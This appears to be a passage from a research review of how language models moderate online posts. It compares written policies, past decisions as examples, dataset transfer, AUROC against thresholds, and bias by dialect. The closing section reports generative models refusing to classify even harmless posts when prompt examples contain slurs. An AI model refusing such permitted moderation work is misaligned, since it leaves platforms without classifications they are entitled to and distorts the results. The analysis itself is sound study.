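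The experiment has no zero-shot condition, so it can't show whether examples from either source were better than none. The way the researchers selected posts also makes the filter appear to catch a larger share of harmful posts than it would in use. They had Llama classify 15,000 random posts with 48 examples, then took 1,500 of the 2,384 posts it flagged and 1,500 of the 12,616 it did not. Each unflagged post in the test therefore represents about eight in the original sample, while each flagged post represents fewer than two. With public examples, Llama found 88 percent of harmful posts in the test. If it made roughly the same decisions in the test as in the initial classification, it would have found only about 60 percent in the original sample.

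### Classifiers trained on other datasets

Most evidence of poor transfer in hate speech detection concerns models that researchers have fine-tuned, not prompts with examples. The two can behave differently.

Edman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 36 English datasets with about 650,000 training items and called the result HIPPO. To test transfer, they also trained versions with one dataset left out and tested each version on the dataset it had not seen. The table gives scores, mostly macro-F1, for four tasks and the average for all 17.

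| Task | Zero-shot | Trained on other datasets only | Trained on all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogynous or not (AMI18) | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| Hateful, offensive or neither (HateXplain) | 46.8 | 60.1 | 69.5 |
| Target and aggression of hateful tweets (HatEval) | 33.3 | 29.3 | 80.0 |
| Targeted or not (HASOC) | 63.4 | 44.0 | 52.8 |
| Average of 17 tasks | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |

Training on other datasets worked very well for misogyny, probably because two of them also cover hostility towards women, but it lowered the scores on 6 of the 17 tasks. Three of those six involve deciding whether a post is targeted, and the datasets' guidelines conflict on this. The share of posts labelled as targeted also differs, from 51 percent in HatEval to 85 and 88 percent in the other two datasets. A model that has thoroughly learned one group's definition can do worse under another group's definition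 than a model that has learned neither.

The HatEval score of 80.0 after training on all datasets shows that the model can learn the task from enough of the right labels. GPT-5 mini, a stronger model without those labels, scored 35.0 on HatEval and averaged 55.3 over all 17 tasks, only about 5 points above the much smaller Qwen3 4B before training. A model can't work out which convention a group of annotators followed just by knowing more about language in general.

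The results for memes are similar. Qwen2-VL 7B classified 64.1 percent of HarMeme correctly before fine-tuning, 85.9 percent after training on HarMeme itself, and 55.2 percent after training on HatefulMemes. Adding four HarMeme examples to the prompt raised the last figure to 62.4 percent, still below the model's score before fine-tuning. Mei and colleagues also trained the model on HatefulMemes so that memes with the same label had similar internal representations, then classified each HarMeme item by a weighted vote of its nearest neighbours among labelled HarMeme items. This reached 81.7 percent, while the same model scored 60.3 percent when it answered directly.

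The labelled memes therefore contained a lot of information about what counts as harmful in HarMeme, but four of them in a prompt conveyed little of it. The comparison isn't quite equal, since the vote could use more memes and improved until it used about 20. However, adding examples to the prompt had not steadily improved the results, so the number of examples can't fully explain the difference.

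Transfer between languages fails in a similar way. After full training on English data, Qwen3 4B classified hate speech in other languages worse overall than it did zero-shot. It did especially badly on slurs, which differ from language to language, and on posts in Arabic and Hindi. Edman and colleagues also trained a lighter version on only 1,000 items from each English dataset, to introduce the model to the subject without tying it too closely to English. This version did about as well as the zero-shot model on most of these tasks and usually beat it on a set of short diagnostic cases.

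## Written rules and past decisions in moderation prompts

A platform can tell a model how to moderate by giving it written rules, past decisions as examples, or both. Examples have often added little in hate speech detection, but a platform's own decisions might show how it interprets a vague rule. Testing this requires adding the decisions while keeping the rules and answer options the same. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models this way in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. Past decisions generally helped one model, but they often changed how many posts the other flagged without making it better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

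### Policies as prompts

Traditionally, annotators label posts according to a platform's policy, and a classifier learns from the labels without seeing the policy. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer approach, which puts the policy text in a language model's prompt. The platform can then change a rule by editing a sentence instead of collecting new labels.

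The exact wording of a policy affects individual decisions, even when average accuracy barely changes. Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o mini sort playlist requests from a music platform into six categories, including hate, self-harm and "not violating". Accuracy was 78.97 percent with a concise version of the policy and 78.90 percent with a version that had altered punctuation, but the two versions led to different decisions on some of the same requests. More detailed policies worked better on average, but the added details included both facts and examples, so the result doesn't show how much the examples contributed.

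Some developers now offer models made for this purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a reasoning model that takes a policy and a text and writes out its reasoning along with its decision. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) announces a much smaller model, a public preview from August 2026, which takes the policy as a yes-or-no question. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains how to turn the answer into a score:

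score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no measure how strongly the model favours each answer. By default, a post counts as a violation if its score is above 0.5, but a platform can change this threshold. In Mistral's example, a children's education site receives a request for a scary story about monsters that eat people. The score is 0.531, so the site would flag the request at a threshold of 0.5 and allow it at 0.7.

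### How a shorter list of answers can look like learning

Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, and Laya, an open-source alternative. Both are "System One" models, which read ordinary text but return an answer of a fixed data type instead of generating text. They answer a "Choice" question with one option from a list and a "Noul" question with the probability that a statement is true.

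For each post, the researchers retrieved the five most similar past cases, which they call precedents. They varied whether the prompt contained written rules, precedents or both. They also varied the list of allowed answers, because precedents can shorten it. If a community has 12 rules, there are 13 possible answers, including "No rules broken", and a random guess is right about 8 percent of the time. If the five precedents involve only two of the rules and the model may choose only those two or "No rules broken", a random guess is right 33 percent of the time, provided the correct answer is still on the list.

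The effect is clear on PluRule, a set of Reddit comment pairs in which one comment breaks a rule of its community and the other does not. The table gives results for 2,829 pairs. An answer counts as correct only if it names the right rule or correctly finds no violation.

| Prompt | Allowed answers | Jev, correct | Jev, right rule found | Jev, harmless comments passed | Laya, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
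| Rules | All rules | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% | 35.8% |
| Rules | Rules with a training case | 54.7% | 24.1% | 85.3% | 46.4% |
| Rules and precedents | All rules | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% | 37.1% |
| Precedents | Rules in the precedents | 58.3% | 26.5% | 90.0% | 47.3% |

Shortening the list of rules raised Jev's score by 6.3 points with no precedents in the prompt, and Laya's by 10.6 points. But Jev correctly identified fewer violations, because the right rule was often missing from the list. Its score rose only because it passed more harmless comments. In some cases "No rules broken" was the only option left, so the answer was fixed without running the model.

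The highest score in the table, Jev's 58.3 percent, is therefore misleading. It is slightly above the 57.7 percent that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored in an earlier study when given the surrounding discussion, but Jev named the right rule for only 26.5 percent of violations. GPT-5.2 named the right rule for 40.9 percent even when given only the comment. Always answering "No rules broken" would score 50 percent, more than Laya scored under any condition in the table.

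The comparison that isolates the effect of precedents keeps all the rules in the prompt and all the answers on the list. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers under these conditions. HateModerate consists of sentences that Facebook's hate speech policy either allows or prohibits under one of 41 headings.

| Benchmark | Jev, rules only | Jev, with precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, with precedents |
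|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six largest communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| PluRule, test set | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| HateModerate | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Jev's gains are too large to be chance. Even the smallest, 5.2 points, has a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.4 to 6.0. In the six large communities, Mazzoni and Failla could retrieve precedents from the evaluation data, though never from the same pair. When they repeated that test with precedents only from the training data and a fuller version of the prompt, Jev still gained 11.4 points.

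Laya's scores on HateModerate show why a single measure isn't enough. With rules alone, it caught every violation because it flagged every sentence, but it named the right heading for only 10.4 percent of violations. With precedents, that share rose to 25.4 percent, but it still flagged nearly every sentence.

Precedents can help even when their labels mean nothing to the model. In another HateModerate test, Mazzoni and Failla left out the written policy and replaced its headings with arbitrary codes, so Jev had only the precedents to learn the codes from. It scored 52.5 percent, versus 50.9 percent when the precedents had readable headings. Jev may just have copied the code of the most similar case. Comparing it with a plain majority vote among the five precedents would test this. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a moderation system built on such votes, in which a past case counts only if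 it is similar enough to the new post.

### AUROC and the decision threshold

The other three benchmarks have no written rules, and the model only has to judge whether a post is offensive or unsafe. Here precedents can raise accuracy by improving discrimination, meaning how well the scores separate harmful posts from harmless ones, or by shifting all the scores up or down so that more posts fall on the right side of the threshold.

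AUROC, which Mei and colleagues call AUC in their meme study, measures only how well scores separate harmful posts from harmless ones. It is the chance that a random harmful post scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing.

Suppose three harmful posts score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30, and three harmless ones score 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags nothing and is right about three of the six posts. The harmful post has the higher score in 8 of the 9 pairs of one harmful and one harmless post, so the AUROC is 0.89. Suppose that examples in the prompt then add 0.12 to every score. Two harmful posts cross the threshold, and the model is right about five of the six, but the AUROC is still 0.89. Lowering the threshold to 0.38 would have flagged the same two posts without any examples.

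The table shows how five precedents changed the answers to Noul questions. OLID contains tweets. Mazzoni and Failla used offensive and normal posts from HateXplain but no hateful ones. ModerationBench contains posts from the social network Bluesky, and its flagging rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Benchmark and model | AUROC, no precedents | AUROC, 5 precedents | Flagged, no precedents | Flagged, 5 precedents |
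|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID, Jev | 0.789 | 0.816 | 47% | 40% |
| OLID, Laya | 0.800 | 0.702 | 34% | 74% |
| HateXplain, Jev | 0.749 | 0.755 | 81% | 67% |
| HateXplain, Laya | 0.604 | 0.515 | 61% | 97% |
| ModerationBench, Jev | 0.902 | 0.940 | 25% | 32% |
| ModerationBench, Laya | 0.658 | 0.723 | 41% | 77% |

On HateXplain, precedents raised Laya's F1 from 57.3 to 59.3 percent, but its AUROC fell almost to chance. Laya was flagging 97 percent of posts, and flagging every post would give an F1 of about 59 percent. On ModerationBench, precedents helped Laya's scores separate the posts better, but its accuracy fell from 62.2 to 50.5 percent because its threshold was badly placed.

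Jev's discrimination improved on all three benchmarks, but only very slightly on HateXplain. Its accuracy there rose by 7 points, probably in large part because it had been flagging 81 percent of posts when only about 42 percent were offensive. A better threshold might have achieved much of this gain without precedents.

The ModerationBench result may also overstate how much precedents would help in practice. Mazzoni and Failla pooled four kinds of posts, including ordinary posts from news organisations and universities, and posts that Bluesky had already moderated. A search for cases similar to a news post will tend to return other news posts, nearly all of which are safe. Separate results for each kind of post would show whether precedents also help with hard cases.

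### Typed answers and generated text

A typed answer always has a valid form, so examples can't improve Jev's or Laya's scores by teaching them the format. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out one of the main benefits of examples for models that write their answers. Jev and Laya don't write out reasoning or explain a decision to the person whose post is removed. A Choice question allows only one answer, so Mazzoni and Failla had to remove 175 HateModerate sentences that broke several rules at once. A platform could instead ask a separate Noul question about each rule.

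Typed answers come with numbers that can help decide which posts need human review. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe trains Jev so that answers with a probability of 80 percent are right about 80 percent of the time. Choice questions return a separate confidence value, which reflects how concentrated the probabilities are. On ModerationBench, 72 percent of Jev's answers had a confidence of at least 0.8, and 94 percent of those were right. On the PluRule test set, only 68 percent of answers at that confidence level were right, so a platform has to check any confidence cutoff on its own posts.

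Results from two System One models provide little evidence about generative models. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested generative models on the original version of ModerationBench, with images. It compared Bluesky's full policy with prompts that contained ten past decisions for each type of violation and ten safe posts. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples, which cost 2.7 times as much to use. The open model Gemma 4 caught 67 percent of unsafe posts with the policy and 92 percent with the examples, but its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31. Precision and recall alone can't show whether the examples changed Gemma's ability to tell unsafe posts from safe ones or only its threshold for flagging them.

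Majumdar and colleagues got much worse results when they chose the past violations most similar to each post, because the models then flagged too much. Similar cases improved Jev's results, but the two studies drew them from different sets of posts. Majumdar and colleagues searched only posts that Bluesky had moderated, so a harmless post on a sensitive subject probably appeared beside dozens of similar posts labelled as violations. Mazzoni and Failla searched safe and unsafe posts together, so the prompt for a harmless post could also include harmless precedents.

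Shieldstral flagged 34 percent of the random posts under Bluesky's policy, although human annotators considered only 2.7 percent unsafe. It caught nearly all of the unsafe ones, so a higher threshold might remove many false alarms.

### A test with four prompts

A platform can find out what examples contribute to its own prompt by running four versions on the same posts:

| Prompt | What it contains |
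|---|---|
| Rules alone | The written policy and the full list of answers |
| Rules with examples | The same, plus past decisions from the platform |
| Shuffled labels | The same examples, with their labels exchanged at random |
| Another platform | The same number of examples from elsewhere, about equally long |

If a prompt with rules and correctly labeled examples does better than one with rules alone, the examples help. If the same examples with shuffled labels do just as well, the benefit comes from the format, the label names or the kind of text, not from the decisions. If examples from another platform do just as well, the platform doesn't need to collect its own. The platform should relabel the outside examples under its own rules, since otherwise both the texts and the meaning of the labels would differ.

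Shuffling the labels within a prompt does nothing if all its examples have the same label, which often happens when each post gets its own five nearest cases. It is then better to shuffle the labels of the whole collection before the search. The test also needs several random draws of examples and several shuffles, with the same list of answers throughout. If the model returns scores, the platform should compare AUROC, and choose a threshold for each prompt on separate posts before comparing accuracy.

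Suppose that on 1,000 posts, adding examples corrects 60 errors and causes 40 new ones. These figures are invented. Accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, but the evidence for a real gain is weaker than the size of the test suggests. The 900 posts on which the prompts are both right or both wrong don't favour either prompt. If the examples had no real effect on accuracy, each of the other 100 posts would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The exact two-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40:

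p = 2 × P(at least 60 heads in 100 tosses) ≈ 0.057

This p-value is just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With the same proportions on 2,000 posts, p would be about 0.006. The number of changed answers matters as much as the net gain. If examples corrected 25 errors and caused 5, accuracy would also rise by 2 points, but p would be about 0.0003.

The type of error matters too. If 50 of the 60 corrected errors were false alarms, and 35 of the 40 new ones are hateful posts that the model now misses, false alarms fall by 45 and misses rise by 25. A higher threshold for flagging posts would shift errors in the same way, and a platform that wants to catch hate speech may consider this a loss despite the higher accuracy.

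### Errors by group and dialect

Overall accuracy can also rise while accuracy for one group falls. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 posts are in a minority dialect, and the examples correct 4 errors among them but cause 14. Accuracy falls by 10 points on these posts and rises by 3.3 points on the rest. The p-value for the dialect posts alone is about 0.03, but with so few posts the size of the loss is uncertain. A platform can estimate such losses more precisely by adding more posts from small groups to the test.

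Past decisions can cause such a loss directly. Mazzoni and Failla point out that classifiers can inherit annotators' biases and give disproportionate scores to dialect or to text that mentions an identity. They also note that retrieved precedents may reproduce old inconsistencies and biases. Searching for precedents by similar wording could make this worse. If moderators used to remove harmless posts in a dialect, the search is likely to return those mistakes for a new post in that dialect. Outdated decisions cause a similar problem when a rule changes. *Case as Judge* has moderators search for the affected cases and correct their labels.

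Neither Mazzoni and Failla nor Majumdar and colleagues measured errors by group. Majumdar and colleagues note that bias can affect the people who write posts or the people the posts target, and can come from the model, the policy or the examples. False alarms mainly hurt writers and missed violations mainly hurt targets, so the platform should count each type of error separately for each group. Comparing results from the four prompts can then help locate the cause of a gap between groups. If the gap is already there with rules alone, the examples can't have caused it. If it appears with correct labels but not with shuffled ones, the past decisions are the likely cause.

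### Refusals caused by offensive examples

Examples for hate speech detection contain slurs and threats, which may cause a generative model to refuse to answer even when the new post is harmless. A platform may not be able to prevent this with an instruction. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, explain that the model developer's instructions take priority over the platform's.

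The results should list refusals separately. Suppose a model refuses to classify 30 of 1,000 posts, and 24 of them are hateful. Counting refusals as "hateful" credits the model with 24 correct answers it never gave, while leaving them out removes many of the worst posts from the test. Restricting the output to the allowed labels, as Palla and colleagues did, can hide refusals, because a model that would have refused must still choose a label. If refusals are rare with rules alone but become more common when examples are added, and equally so with correct and shuffled labels, the cause is more likely to be the text of the examples than their labels. The platform could then try milder examples of the same rules.
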